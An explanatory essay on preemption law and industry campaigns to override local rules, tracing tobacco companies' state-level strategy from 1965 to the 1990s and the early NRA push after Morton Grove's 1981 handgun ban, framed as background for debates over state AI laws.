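# Industry preemption campaigns in tobacco and firearms, and what they show about state AI laws

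## What preemption is and why industries seek it

Preemption is the use of a higher government's law to remove or limit a lower government's power to make law on a subject. In the United States, Congress can preempt the states, and both Congress and state legislatures can preempt cities and counties. Preemption is common in American law, in fields such as banking, air travel and medical devices. It is also a political strategy, which tobacco companies pursued from the 1960s on and gun groups later adopted. Since 2025, parts of the AI industry have asked Congress and the White House to override state AI laws. The two older campaigns made progress in most states. *Population, demographic and socioeconomic characteristics associated with state preemption laws* (Pagán, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2018, 45 states barred local governments from passing at least some firearm rules,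 and 38 did so for tobacco.

### Congress over the states, states over their cities

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a judge who finds a real conflict between a federal and a state law must apply the federal one. But Congress can act only under a power the Constitution lists, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce, and it cannot give orders to state governments.

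The leading authority on that second limit is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). In 1992 Congress had made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" sports betting, without making the betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey legalised sports betting in 2012 but lost in the lower federal courts. In 2014 it tried again by repealing parts of its old ban. The sports leagues sued again, and the Supreme Court sided with the state. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for seven justices on the central point, held that Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law or to refrain from passing one. A valid preemption provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and it must regulate private actors. The ban on state authorisation failed because it gave private people no federal right and placed no federal restriction on them.

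A preemption clause can be valid even if it looks like an order to the states. In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, Congress wrote that "no State . . . shall enact or enforce any law" on airline prices, routes or services. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service legal primer for members of Congress, explains that the clause is valid because the Supreme Court reads it as giving airlines a federal right to do business free of such state rules. Anyone drafting a federal ban on state laws therefore needs to identify a private party whose conduct the statute protects or restricts. A contributor to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that even a moratorium on state AI laws would pass this test, though he thinks broad preemption without a federal standard is a bad idea.

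Cities have no comparable protection against their own state. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the U.S. Supreme Court treated municipalities as subdivisions that the state creates and wholly controls. A state legislature may order its cities to stop legislating, which is the kind of order that *Murphy* bars Congress from giving to states.

Any protection cities have against preemption comes from state law, through home rule. In the mid-nineteenth century, most states followed Dillon's Rule, which limited a city to the powers the state had expressly granted and those that necessarily followed from them. States began giving cities broader authority in the 1870s. *The Troubling Turn in State Preemption* (Briffault, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) divides home rule into initiative and immunity. Initiative is the power to act without first asking the legislature, and at least forty states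 grant it in some significant form. Only about fifteen states offer any immunity, which is protection against state laws that would override local ones.

Cities occasionally win by claiming immunity. After Ohio's legislature overrode Cleveland's ban on trans fats in restaurants, the city sued, and in 2013 a state appeals court restored the ban on home-rule grounds. But Briffault (2021), in *Preemption*, concludes that the state usually wins, and that even where a state constitution protects local laws, judges have mostly limited that protection to purely local matters.

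### Floors, ceilings and the clauses that create them

Suppose a state sets a speed limit of 65 miles per hour and a city in that state sets a limit of 35. A driver who stays under 35 obeys both, but whether the city's limit is valid depends on what the state intended. If the state limit is a floor, meaning a minimum standard, the city may be stricter. If it is a ceiling, drivers have a right to go 65 and the city's limit is void. Briffault, who uses this example, shows that judges can answer this question differently. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court upheld a Topeka ordinance against vaping under the age of 21, although the state's minimum age was 18. The same year, a Michigan appeals court struck down a county's minimum age of 21 for buying tobacco because it interpreted the state's minimum age of 18 as giving people that age a right to buy it.

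Legislators can settle the matter by writing the answer into the statute, which is express preemption. The wording matters a great deal, and a few specimens from federal law show the range:

- Ceiling: under the U.S. Code's *Preemption* section on cigarettes, "No requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health shall be imposed" by state law on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes.
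- Floor: the federal law on electronic fund transfers leaves a state law standing "if the protection such law affords any consumer is greater" than the federal protection.
- Anti-preemption clause, which declares that a law does not displace stricter state or local law: in the FDA's *Section 916 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, Congress preserved state and local power to adopt tobacco measures "in addition to, or more stringent than" the federal ones.
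- Savings clause, which lists powers that a preemptive law leaves alone: the same section sets a ceiling on product standards and labelling, then adds that the ceiling "does not apply to requirements relating to the sale, distribution, possession" or use of tobacco.

Federal gun law contains a provision similar to the anti-preemption clause. In *Effect on State law* (U.S. Code, 2019), a 1968 provision, Congress disclaimed any intent "to occupy the field" and left state gun laws in force unless they directly conflict with federal law.

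Implied preemption is preemption that courts infer when a statute is silent. The Congressional Research Service describes two forms. In field preemption, federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state law, as in nuclear safety. In conflict preemption, a company either cannot obey both laws at once or would frustrate the purposes of Congress by obeying the state law. Courts can find implied preemption even when a statute has a savings clause, which preserves some state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal regulation impliedly barred suits against a carmaker, even though the car-safety statute expressly preserved common-law liability.

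Courts also disagree about when a local rule obstructs a higher one. Colorado's highest court struck down local bans on fracking as obstacles to state oil and gas policy, while New York's upheld one. The Supreme Court has been inconsistent in presuming that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. Because industries cannot count on courts to find implied preemption, they have a strong reason to lobby for an express clause.

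Such a clause can also stop lawsuits. Federal pesticide law bars state labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held 7–2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that this wording blocked a plaintiff's claim that the maker of the weedkiller Roundup had failed to warn of cancer (Greenberg Traurig, *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*, 2026). The Court reasoned that a state tort duty is itself a labelling requirement, and that this one would have forced Monsanto to add a warning that federal law did not require. Injured people can still sue for damages under a state duty that matches the federal one.

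### Why an industry changes the level at which it fights

An industry that dislikes a proposed rule can argue against it on the merits or try to move the decision to a government where it expects to do better. The American Public Health Association's policy statement *Impact of Preemptive Laws on Public Health* (2015) describes two direct benefits of moving the decision to a higher level of government. The higher government may adopt a weaker rule than the lower ones were considering, and the industry then has only one set of requirements to meet. The statement adds that the industry faces fewer fights, and quotes the tobacco industry's admission that "we could never win at the local level."

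Invented figures can illustrate the saving from fewer fights. Suppose 100 cities in a state are each considering an ordinance that would cost the industry $1 million. Opposing one ordinance costs $0.2 million and succeeds 60 percent of the time. Opposing all 100 costs $20 million, and the industry still loses in 40 cities on average, which costs another $40 million, for a total of $60 million. Its chance of winning all 100 is close to zero. Even with a 95 percent chance in each city, it would win all 100 less than 1 percent of the time.

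Suppose the industry instead asks the state legislature for a law that voids all such ordinances. The campaign costs $5 million and has a 50 percent chance of success. If it fails, the industry goes back to fighting in the cities, which costs $60 million. The expected cost is $5 million plus half of $60 million, or $35 million. The same reasoning applies to Congress, assuming fifty identical states and a $100 million federal campaign with only a 20 percent chance of success.

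| Strategy (invented figures) | Cost of each fight | Chance of winning each | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cities, one by one | $0.2 million | 60% | $60 million |
| One legislature, then the cities if that fails | $5 million | 50% | $35 million |
| 50 legislatures, each with its cities as fallback | $5 million | 50% | $1,750 million |
| Congress, then the 50 legislatures if that fails | $100 million | 20% | $1,500 million |

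On these figures, the legislature is worth trying if the chance of success is above about 8 percent, and Congress if it is above about 6 percent. An industry can lose several times at the higher level and still be sensible to try again.

This result assumes that a defeat in the legislature changes nothing. If a legislature that refuses preemption then imposes the rule on the whole state, at a cost of $100 million, the expected cost of going to the legislature rises to $55 million. That is only slightly better than fighting in the cities, and the industry needs at least a 45 percent chance of winning to make the attempt worthwhile. Seeking preemption saves the industry the most money where the higher government is unlikely to act on its own.

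An industry that expects a local movement also has good reason to go to the state legislature early, because local laws spread. Suppose the cities vote in turn, and each ordinance that passes raises the chance of passage in every later city by half a percentage point. The expected number of ordinances rises from 40 to about 52, with 23 in the first fifty cities and 29 in the next fifty. Fighting city by city now costs $72 million, against $41 million for going to the legislature first, so the gap has widened. An ordinance in the first city costs the industry about $1.6 million, including the cost of the later ordinances it encourages. If each ordinance also takes a percentage point off the industry's chance in the legislature, that chance falls from 50 percent to about 27 percent by the time fifty cities have voted.

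Local laws do spread. Local limits on indoor smoking served as the model for later state laws, and calorie counts on restaurant menus went from a New York City rule in 2006 to an act of Congress in 2010. According to the APHA statement, preemption can also break up the movements behind such laws, because residents lose their reason to organise once a legislature has closed an issue.

Hodge and Corbett (2016) note in *Legal Preemption and the Prevention of Chronic Conditions* that an industry may keep a local bill from being introduced merely by claiming that it is preempted, since few cities can afford a long and uncertain lawsuit. In their example, the pressure came from the state. Officials in Tempe, Arizona, dropped a plan for paid sick leave after the legislature threatened to withhold the city's state funding.

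The evidence for these motives is stronger for tobacco than for guns or AI. Litigation forced the cigarette companies to release internal papers that show what executives told one another about local laws. For guns and AI, the record is mostly public material such as bill texts, lobbying and campaign-finance filings, speeches and press reports. Those sources show what a company asked for and often what it spent, but they are weaker evidence of its motives.

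### The case for one rule and the case for many

Companies' complaints about a patchwork of laws have some basis. A firm that sells one product nationwide pays for redesign, legal advice and separate stock when laws differ between jurisdictions. Oliva and Langer (2022), lawyers who represent tobacco manufacturers and retailers, describe a market in which some places impose very strict limits and others none. Bayer, which owns Monsanto, argued in a statement on Business Wire in April 2026 that preemption was necessary to avoid "a patchwork of 50 different warning labels."

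Defenders of preemption also argue that federal agencies have technical expertise and a national view that city officials and juries lack. In AI, they worry partly that states will define terms differently. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* reports that Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, said in 2025 that differing state privacy laws had become "manageable" because they share concepts, but he doubted that state AI laws would align as well.

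The public also has an interest in uniform rules. A local rule applies only within the town, so a sales ban may do little more than send buyers to the next one. Towns can also shift burdens onto their neighbours, for instance by zoning out affordable housing. Briffault and colleagues, who sharply criticize recent state preemption, accept preemption as a legitimate check on such parochialism. In a few settings a single rule is nearly indispensable, as with smoking on aircraft that cross several states.

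The first argument for local authority is that it allows experiments. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. In *Intrastate Preemption*, the legal scholar Paul Diller applies this idea to local government, with its 15,000 municipalities and 3,000 counties. Many small trials show what works, and a failed one does limited damage. Local officials are also easier for residents to reach, and a city can act on a problem that the legislature has not noticed or does not want to address.

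Which case is stronger seems to depend on what the rule governs. The complaint about fifty labels is reasonable because a manufacturer prints one label for everybody. It has much less force against a rule on where people may smoke, which a restaurant owner can follow without knowing any other town's law. Section 916 roughly follows this division, reserving product standards and labelling to the federal government and leaving states and cities free to regulate sale and use. The problem of the town line calls for a higher government to set a minimum standard, which need not stop any city from going further.

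Arguments for a uniform rule also assume that there will be a rule. Pagán and colleagues observe that states often preempt local governments without adopting any policy of their own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws likewise offered no federal replacement for most of what it would have blocked. Preemption without a replacement cuts companies' compliance costs, but it doesn't put an expert regulator in the city council's place or stop harm from spreading between towns.

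## Tobacco companies turn to state legislatures, 1965–1993

### The federal labelling acts and *Cipollone*

The tobacco industry's first preemption law came from Congress. In 1964 the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then announced a rule requiring packs and advertisements to warn that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Before the rule took effect, Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required a milder warning on packs, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and none in advertisements. The Act also barred the states and the FTC from requiring anything more, though the bar on advertising rules was set to expire in mid-1969.

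As that date approached, the California Senate voted to ban all cigarette advertising in the state, and federal regulators prepared their own restrictions. Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971 and strengthened the warning to say that smoking "is dangerous to your health". It also rewrote the preemption clause. The 1965 text had stopped states from requiring a "statement" about smoking and health. The new text, which is still in the U.S. Code, barred any state "requirement or prohibition" on advertising or promotion and had no end date, so it gave the companies lasting protection from separate state advertising rules.

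Congress said it wanted to keep "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules from impeding commerce, but that doesn't explain why the single national warning had to be weak.

In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court decided what the two clauses preempted. Rose Cipollone had started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984, and her family sued three cigarette companies under New Jersey law. The Court held that the 1965 clause stopped legislatures and agencies from mandating particular warnings but did not bar damages suits. The justices split on the 1969 clause. Justice Stevens, writing for four of them, read "requirement" to include a legal duty that a jury enforces by awarding damages. Three justices would have let all the claims proceed, and two would have blocked more of them than Stevens did.

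Under the Stevens opinion, a smoker could no longer argue that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings. Suits over false statements, broken express promises and conspiracy survived, as did failure-to-warn claims about advertising before the 1969 act took effect. The federal clause therefore blocked some lawsuits as well as limiting state advertising rules. In the Roundup case of 2026, the Court read the word "requirement" the same way.

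### Local ordinances and the choice of the statehouse

Neither federal act dealt with where people could smoke or who could buy cigarettes. In the 1970s, small groups of nonsmokers began asking for rules on indoor smoking. *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach 2000) describes the groups in California. Stanton Glantz took part in many of the events, so the book is partly a firsthand account.

Arizona restricted smoking in places such as elevators, libraries and theatres in 1973, and Minnesota required separate smoking areas in restaurants and workplaces in 1975. Minnesota's was the last such law that the tobacco industry did not fight hard. In 1976 a volunteer group called Group Against Smoking Pollution proposed nonsmoking sections to the city council of Berkeley, California. The council passed the proposal 9–0 in April 1977, after a year of meetings with restaurateurs and merchants. The campaigners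 then asked the California legislature for a statewide law, but the industry blocked the bill. Their 1978 ballot initiative also failed.

Those three attempts are useful to compare because the people and the proposal were roughly the same each time and only the level of government changed. Peter Hanauer, a lawyer who helped run the campaigns, thought they had won in Berkeley because lobbyists could not defeat people "who had the ears of their neighbors" on the council. The industry had the advantage in the state capital. Yeung (1999), in *Opening Pandora's Box*, counted more than 30 bills to raise California's tobacco tax in the 21 years before 1988, all of which failed.

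The industry already knew from polling why indoor smoking rules were a serious threat. In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, reported to the Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association and lobbying arm, that nearly six in ten people believed smoking harmed nonsmokers nearby. Nearly half of smokers agreed. Roper called this the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced. Earlier setbacks, such as the pack warnings, had concerned only the harm smokers did to themselves.

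Local rules multiplied in the 1980s. By the end of 1995, about 1,006 communities had a tobacco ordinance, according to *Preemption in tobacco control* (1997), a review by Michael Siegel and colleagues. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights' *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* collects industry remarks on the problem. The advocacy group chose these quotations to make a case, but each has a date and a publication or document number, and they come from several companies over a decade. In 1986 Raymond Pritchard of the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson told a trade journal that the industry had a fairly good record against state restrictions and a worse one against local measures. He warned that it could lose "just as decisively in bits and pieces". In 1990 Walker Merryman of the Tobacco Institute said that the country had 95,000 local units of government and that the industry's resources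 were finite. He said the smart course was "to limit the potential for mischief".

Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, admitted in 1995 that the industry "could never win at the local level." His statement alone is weaker evidence because he had turned against his old employers, but Pritchard and Merryman said much the same thing while still working for the industry.

Executives also had a financial reason to fight indoor smoking rules, which cost restaurants little but reduced cigarette sales. Ellen Merlo of Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, wrote in 1994 that smokers who could not light up at work, in shops or in restaurants "are going to smoke less", and that sales would fall faster as a result.

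### The first state ceilings and the goal of 1989

Sources disagree about which state first barred local tobacco rules. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 11* begins with Florida, whose 1985 clean indoor air act reserved the regulation of smoking to the state and overrode city and county ordinances. *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999), published in MMWR, the weekly bulletin of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists New Jersey as the first, in 1982. Florida is the better starting point for the campaign that followed because its law covered smoking as a whole, while New Jersey's barred only local rules on smoking in health-care facilities and doctors' offices.

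Florida passed its law before the industry had a national plan. In June 1988 a speaker told the Tobacco Institute's executive committee that its staff intended to "set the legislative agenda" in the states where they worked, according to SourceWatch's *Tobacco Institute Public Smoking Program State Activities Division*. SourceWatch is a wiki on corporate influence, and an anti-smoking foundation funded its tobacco pages. The National Cancer Institute reports that the decision to make preemption the Tobacco Institute's legislative goal came in 1989.

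Later internal papers are consistent with that. In 1992 Kurt Malmgren of R.J. Reynolds, another cigarette maker, described preemptive state laws as "the most effective means to counter local challenges". In 1994 Tina Walls of Philip Morris compared her opponents to Pac-Man, gobbling up one community at a time, and wrote that the company was "dead serious about achieving pre-emption in all 50 states". In a 1995 speech quoted in SourceWatch's *Preemptive legislation*, Steven Parrish of Philip Morris reported success in 17 states and repeated the goal of 50. He said the purpose was to protect "the social and physical space" in which adults could smoke.

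### How the industry drafted and moved a preemptive bill

A bill that only took power away from cities would have been hard to defend in public, so preemption usually came as part of a statewide smoking law. The law set modest requirements, such as a nonsmoking section in larger restaurants, and barred cities from going further, for example by requiring restaurants to be smoke-free. Legislators who voted for it could truthfully say that the state now had a clean indoor air act.

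An undated Tobacco Institute plan for Mississippi, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Pro-active proposal Mississippi Smoking Restriction Local Preemption Objective*, shows the order of work. Mississippi had no statewide law on indoor smoking, so the Institute proposed to write one:

1. Choose sponsors in the legislature who will introduce the bill and keep control of it.
2. Put smokers' rights into the text, along with the bar on stricter local rules.
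3. Fix the timetable before introducing the bill, and arrange what the plan calls a "controlled hearing scenario".
4. Send expert witnesses on tobacco smoke and indoor air to brief legislators, allies and reporters, and place favourable opinion articles, using local experts where possible.
5. Run a mail campaign in the home districts of particular legislators, timed to the bill's progress.

It is unclear whether the Institute carried out the whole plan in Mississippi, but Philip Morris had a similar one. SourceWatch's *Pro-Active Legislative Targets* describes a 120-page company report from October 1989 on bills for the coming year. The report states the aim in nearly the same words, including choosing sponsors for the "introduction and control" of legislation. The similar wording suggests that the companies and their trade association worked from a common template.

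For the northeastern states, the 1989 report also advised that naming the industry as the main backer would be "of no value to the effort" and that its role should be "supportive, but not overt". It called for one new bill to be about ventilation standards rather than clean indoor air, a framing that treated smoke as a problem of air flow.

On June 28, 1991, the Smokeless Tobacco Council, the trade association for makers of snuff and chewing tobacco, circulated a memo proposing a bill that would preempt local rules while the companies appeared to oppose it. The memo, which the National Cancer Institute quotes, was a reaction to events in California, where a bill to bar all local tobacco regulation had come before the state assembly. The tactic depends on legislators and reporters who have little time to study a bill and judge it by who supports and opposes it. To them, a tobacco bill that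 tobacco companies are fighting looks like a health measure.

The California bill failed. Goodin (1996), in *Coalition Denounces Legislation*, reported from Missouri that in March 1996 the Coalition on Smoking OR Health, an alliance of the lung, heart and cancer associations, cited the memo as the start of a national campaign. The memo is good evidence that a trade group considered deception, but it doesn't show how often companies faked opposition elsewhere, which by design would be hard to detect.

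Siegel and colleagues describe another method, in which the industry amended health groups' bills instead of writing its own. Health groups would find a sponsor for a tobacco control bill and work it through committee, and then an industry ally would add a clause barring stricter local rules. The sponsors then had to either accept the clause or kill their own bill after months of work. Health groups could reasonably disagree about which to choose, since even a weak statewide rule would immediately cover towns that were never going to pass their own. *Preemption in Tobacco Control*, a later review by Crosbie and Schmidt, lists division within the health community among the campaign's lasting harms.

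Siegel and colleagues also noticed what they called superpreemption bills, which would have removed all local power over tobacco, not just power over one subject such as restaurant smoking. They counted 26 bills containing preemption in the 1996 sessions. Legislatures enacted only two, but lobbyists could bring failed bills back the next year.

House Bill 957 in North Carolina, a tobacco-growing state, let local smoking rules adopted before a cut-off date in 1993 stand but barred cities and counties from passing stronger ones afterward. Local governments hurried to act before the deadline. *The status of local smoking regulations in North Carolina* (Conlisk, Siegel and colleagues, 1995) found that they adopted 89 new regulations, none of which would guarantee any private employee complete protection from smoke at work by the year 2000. The rush shows that there was local demand for rules,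 but it probably also produced hasty and weak ones that local governments could not later strengthen.

Local health boards particularly worried Philip Morris because in some places they could restrict smoking without a city council vote. Merlo discussed how to limit their power when she set out the company's plans in October 1994, according to SourceWatch's *1994 Ellen Merlo speech*.

The companies also tried to keep their opponents busy. A Philip Morris strategy paper summarised in SourceWatch's *Legislated smoking bans* begins with introducing legislation to scatter the resources of "the antis", then pursuing milder laws in a few localities as a diversion. A Philip Morris official named Laufer explained that 535 places in California were considering smoking bans in 1994 and the company could not be in all of them. Preemption removed the need to fight each ban locally.

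### The Synar amendment

In 1992 Congress unintentionally gave the industry a new opening. The Synar amendment, named after Representative Mike Synar of Oklahoma, required every state to ban tobacco sales to people under 18 and to enforce the ban, with unannounced inspections of shops. A state that failed could lose up to 40 percent of its federal grant for treating drug and alcohol abuse. The amendment did not require states to stop cities from passing stricter rules.

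The Synar amendment meant that almost every legislature had to take up a bill on youth sales within a few years, and few members would want to vote against one. The industry's lobbyists could offer a bill that met the federal requirement on paper and contained a sentence reserving the subject to the state. Anyone who objected to that sentence seemed to be putting the state's treatment money at risk. Siegel and colleagues list the amendment among the main vehicles for preemption in these years.

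The dates of the state laws support this account. Only one state barred stricter local rules on youth tobacco sales in 1990, but 22 did by the end of 1999. MMWR reports that 76 percent of the laws in force at the end of 1998 took effect between July 1993 and July 1996, just after Congress acted. Fourteen states also barred local rules on displaying, promoting or giving out samples of tobacco, and all but one of those laws took effect in the same three years. Many legislatures probably passed both kinds of restriction on local rules in one bill, so that a measure on selling cigarettes to teenagers also ended local control over cigarette displays.

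The industry had seen the value of youth-sales bills earlier. In September 1990 the Tobacco Institute drew up a proposal for one in Rhode Island. SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry activity in Rhode Island* quotes its aim of improving legislators' "positive perception of the industry as concerned about the minors issue". The Institute expected little or no support from other industries.

A 1996 dispute in Missouri shows how hard it was to establish who was behind such a bill. Two bills would have created a state division to control alcohol and tobacco, funded its inspectors with a new licence fee, and left cities with no say. Wally Richter of the Missouri branch of the Coalition on Smoking OR Health told Goodin that the tobacco industry was the architect. The sponsor, Senator William McKenna, replied that convenience stores had asked him for the bill. Both could have been right, since shops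 had their own reasons to prefer a single state inspector to a different ordinance in every town, and tobacco companies had good reason to let the shops make the request.

### Allies, front groups and contributions

Tobacco companies needed other people to lobby for them because their own name had become a disadvantage. Ron Saldana of the Tobacco Institute told the *Los Angeles Times* in 1986 that he lost all credibility as soon as anyone identified him, so he worked behind the scenes when he could.

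Restaurants, hotels and bars were the tobacco industry's most useful partners. From 1989 Philip Morris promoted "accommodation", its term for separate seating and better ventilation in place of smoking bans. *Hotel smoking policies and their implementation*, a survey of hotel managers in California, cites industry documents showing that tobacco companies funded and worked with more than 65 hospitality groups in the United States. It adds that the companies told these groups, contrary to the evidence, that smoking bans would hurt their business. In her 1994 speech, Merlo combined accommodation and preemption in the phrase "Accommodation/Pre-emption". She also described pressing Philip Morris's sales force and employees of its subsidiaries Kraft and Miller Beer to lobby for the company.

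Some of these partners were front groups, which present themselves as independent while a sponsor funds or directs them with little or no disclosure. Others, such as restaurant associations with hundreds of paying members, existed before tobacco money arrived and could refuse the industry's requests. In a 1990 planning document, the Tobacco Institute called independence its allies' "greatest strength" but regretted that it also limited how useful they could be. Some restaurant and hotel associations, however, were effectively creations of the tobacco industry. The National Cancer Institute has published an organisational chart of Philip Morris's front groups in California.

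Other groups posed as ordinary citizens. In Massachusetts the industry organized Commuters for Fair Treatment to protest a smoking ban on public transport. The largest effort came in 1993, when Philip Morris set up the National Smokers Alliance with the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller. According to the plan for the Alliance, politicians had restricted smoking freely because "they have felt no political pain", and the Alliance was meant to put pressure on them. It claimed more than three million members. Many were tobacco company employees or people whose names came from industry databases, and they paid no dues. Among other things, the Alliance campaigned for Proposition 188, a 1994 California ballot measure, rejected by voters, that would have replaced local smoking rules with a weaker state law.

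Tobacco companies also gave money directly to legislators. Yeung reports that in 1989 tobacco interests gave an average of $8,500 to each member of the California Assembly and $11,000 to each state senator, and about $126,000 to the Assembly's speaker, Willie Brown. They also spent more than $960,000 on lobbyists' fees, compared with about $600,000 in the years before and after. The fight that year was over how to spend a new tobacco tax, so these sums show how much the industry would spend on an outcome it cared about, not how much it spent on preemption. In a 1996 internal paper on the company's policy for choosing recipients, Philip Morris staff listed officials who shared its views, and then added "leaders who should not be ignored". Even a leader who disagreed with the company could decide which committee received a bill and whether it got a hearing.

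Tobacco companies give to legislators who already agree with them, so a correlation between contributions and legislators' behaviour doesn't alone show that the money changed what they did. Monardi and Glantz (1998), in *Are Tobacco Industry Campaign Contributions Influencing State Legislative Behavior?*, tried to separate the two effects in California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington. They gave each legislator a tobacco policy score based on the judgement of people who followed tobacco politics in that state. They then estimated two equations together, one for the effect of money on the score and one for the effect of the score on money received, and controlled for party, majority membership and leadership positions. After these adjustments, legislators who received more tobacco money still behaved more favourably to the industry.

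The study's scores are observers' ratings, not tallies of votes, and observers who knew which legislators took tobacco money may have rated them lower because of it. Its method of separating cause from effect also depends on assumptions about what influences donations but not behaviour, which the data can't confirm. The six states were not a random sample, and when Ohio was analysed separately, contributions and behaviour had no statistically significant relationship. A general score doesn't show how a legislator voted on preemption. The result makes it plausible that money bought some influence, but it doesn't show that money produced any particular preemptive law.

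### The level playing field

In public, the companies and their hospitality allies argued that businesses needed a level playing field. If one city bans smoking in restaurants and the next one does not, smokers can drive a few miles to eat, and restaurants in the first city may lose customers. A statewide standard puts both cities under the same rule.

This argument for uniformity is sensible, and a restaurant owner could sincerely hold it. But a strict statewide ban would put restaurants on equal terms just as well as a weak statewide law, so the argument does not explain what the tobacco companies asked for. In a 1995 paper on the hospitality industry, quoted by Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, Philip Morris staff wrote that they wanted to be ready to resist attempts to remove preemption or to "strengthen the level of statewide restriction". A company concerned mainly with fairness between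 restaurants would have had no reason to resist a stricter rule for all of them.

Walls's remark that Philip Morris was not "married to any particular form of pre-emption language" also suggests that the company cared less about the details of the state standard than about barring stricter local rules.

### Counting the preemptive states

The National Cancer Institute counts three states with preemptive tobacco laws in 1989, seven by 1991 and 30 by 1998. Other sources give other totals, mostly because they count different things.

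| Count | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 17 states, 1995 | Parrish of Philip Morris | State smoking laws that bar stricter local ones |
| 29 states, by 1996 | Siegel and colleagues | Laws that preempt local authority to regulate tobacco |
| 31 states, 1982–1996 | MMWR | Every state that enacted a ceiling on smoking, youth sales or marketing, including Maine |
| 30 states, 1998 | National Cancer Institute | States with at least one such law still in force |
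| 25 states, since the 1980s | Crosbie and Schmidt | Laws on smoke-free places only, including those later repealed |

The counts of 31 and 30 probably differ because Maine repealed its law in June 1997. The CDC also gives 30 in its June 1999 summary and mentions the repeal.

At the end of 1998, according to MMWR, 18 states barred stricter local rules on smoking in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants, and 13 of them did so for all three. Twenty-one states barred local rules on some aspect of youth sales, and 17 on marketing. Thirty states had at least one of these restrictions, and on average they restricted local rules on nearly two of the three subjects of smoking, youth sales and marketing.

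Counts of states with preemption also differ in how they treat court decisions. The CDC's *Preemptive State Smoke-Free Indoor Air Laws* relied on the wording of statutes. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* defines preemption to include court rulings that stop a city from going beyond the state standard. A state whose statutes don't mention preemption but whose courts have found it implied is included only in the second kind of count.

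According to dates from the CDC and the National Cancer Institute, at least five states had some preemptive law by the end of 1988. These included New Jersey and Florida, as well as Illinois, Michigan and West Virginia, which had barred local warning labels on smokeless tobacco. The 1989 count of three must leave out some of these laws, most likely the narrow ones. If the 1998 total includes narrow laws and the 1989 total does not, the rise from three to 30 is somewhat exaggerated, and the increase on a consistent count would be closer to sixfold than tenfold. Either way, most of the growth came after the Tobacco Institute adopted its goal in 1989, and most of the growth in preemption on youth sales came after the Synar amendment.

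## Gun groups win state preemption and immunity from lawsuits, 1981–2005

### The Morton Grove handgun ban

For most of American history, towns regulated guns more strictly than states did. The Trace (2018), a news site that covers gun violence, gives examples from colonial Boston to the frontier towns of Dodge City and Tombstone. On June 8, 1981, the trustees of Morton Grove, a Chicago suburb, went further than any village before them by banning possession of any handgun in the village that was not "permanently inoperative" (ordinance quoted in *Quilici v. Village of Morton Grove*, N.D. Ill. 1981). The ordinance exempted police officers, prison officials and a few others.

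The trustees hoped other towns would copy them. One told a reporter that gun control would have to be a grass-roots effort, like the movements for child labor and pollution laws (Blocher 2013). At least thirteen Illinois communities banned handguns (Blocher 2013). San Francisco passed a similar ban in 1982, but a court held that California law did not allow it.

Gun owners sued Morton Grove under the state and federal constitutions. The Illinois constitution protects the right to keep and bear arms "subject only to the police power", the government's general authority to protect health and safety. In *Quilici v. Village of Morton Grove* (1982), a divided Seventh Circuit upheld the village's handgun ban. Judge Bauer's majority opinion accepted that handguns are "arms" under the Illinois provision, but the provision's drafters had said that the state could ban some categories of gun as long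 as it did not ban them all. The Second Amendment claim failed because the U.S. Supreme Court had held in 1886 that the amendment restrained only the federal government. The Court declined to hear the case in 1983. In 1984 the Supreme Court of Illinois also upheld the ban, by a single vote, in *Kalodimos v. Village of Morton Grove*.

The plaintiffs had also complained that neighbouring towns could end up with contradictory gun laws. Bauer replied that home rule allowed exactly this kind of local control, but that the Illinois legislature could take the power away in specific areas if it wished. The gun owners had lost in court, but the opinion suggested that they might win in the legislature.

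### The drive in the state legislatures

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's largest organisation of gun owners, used the publicity about Morton Grove to rally its members behind state preemption laws. *Preemption of Local Gun Laws*, a fact sheet revised in 2002, quotes a 1986 statement in which the NRA called preemption its "top legislative priority" in response to the "recent popularity of restrictive local ordinances". According to *The Firearm Preemption Phenomenon*, a law review article, the NRA warned legislators of a "hodgepodge" of local rules and a "snowball effect" leading to wide bans on gun possession. The article adds that the campaign contradicted the NRA's earlier endorsements of local control.

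Gun control groups did little to build on Morton Grove's handgun ban. The national organisations had focused on Congress, and Goss (2004) concluded in *Policy, Politics, and Paradox* that gun rights groups took the political potential of the Illinois bans far more seriously than their opponents did. By the time reformers turned to city councils, most states had preempted local gun laws. One former leader of a national gun control group told Goss that preemption had cost the movement "the ability to rally people around a local issue".

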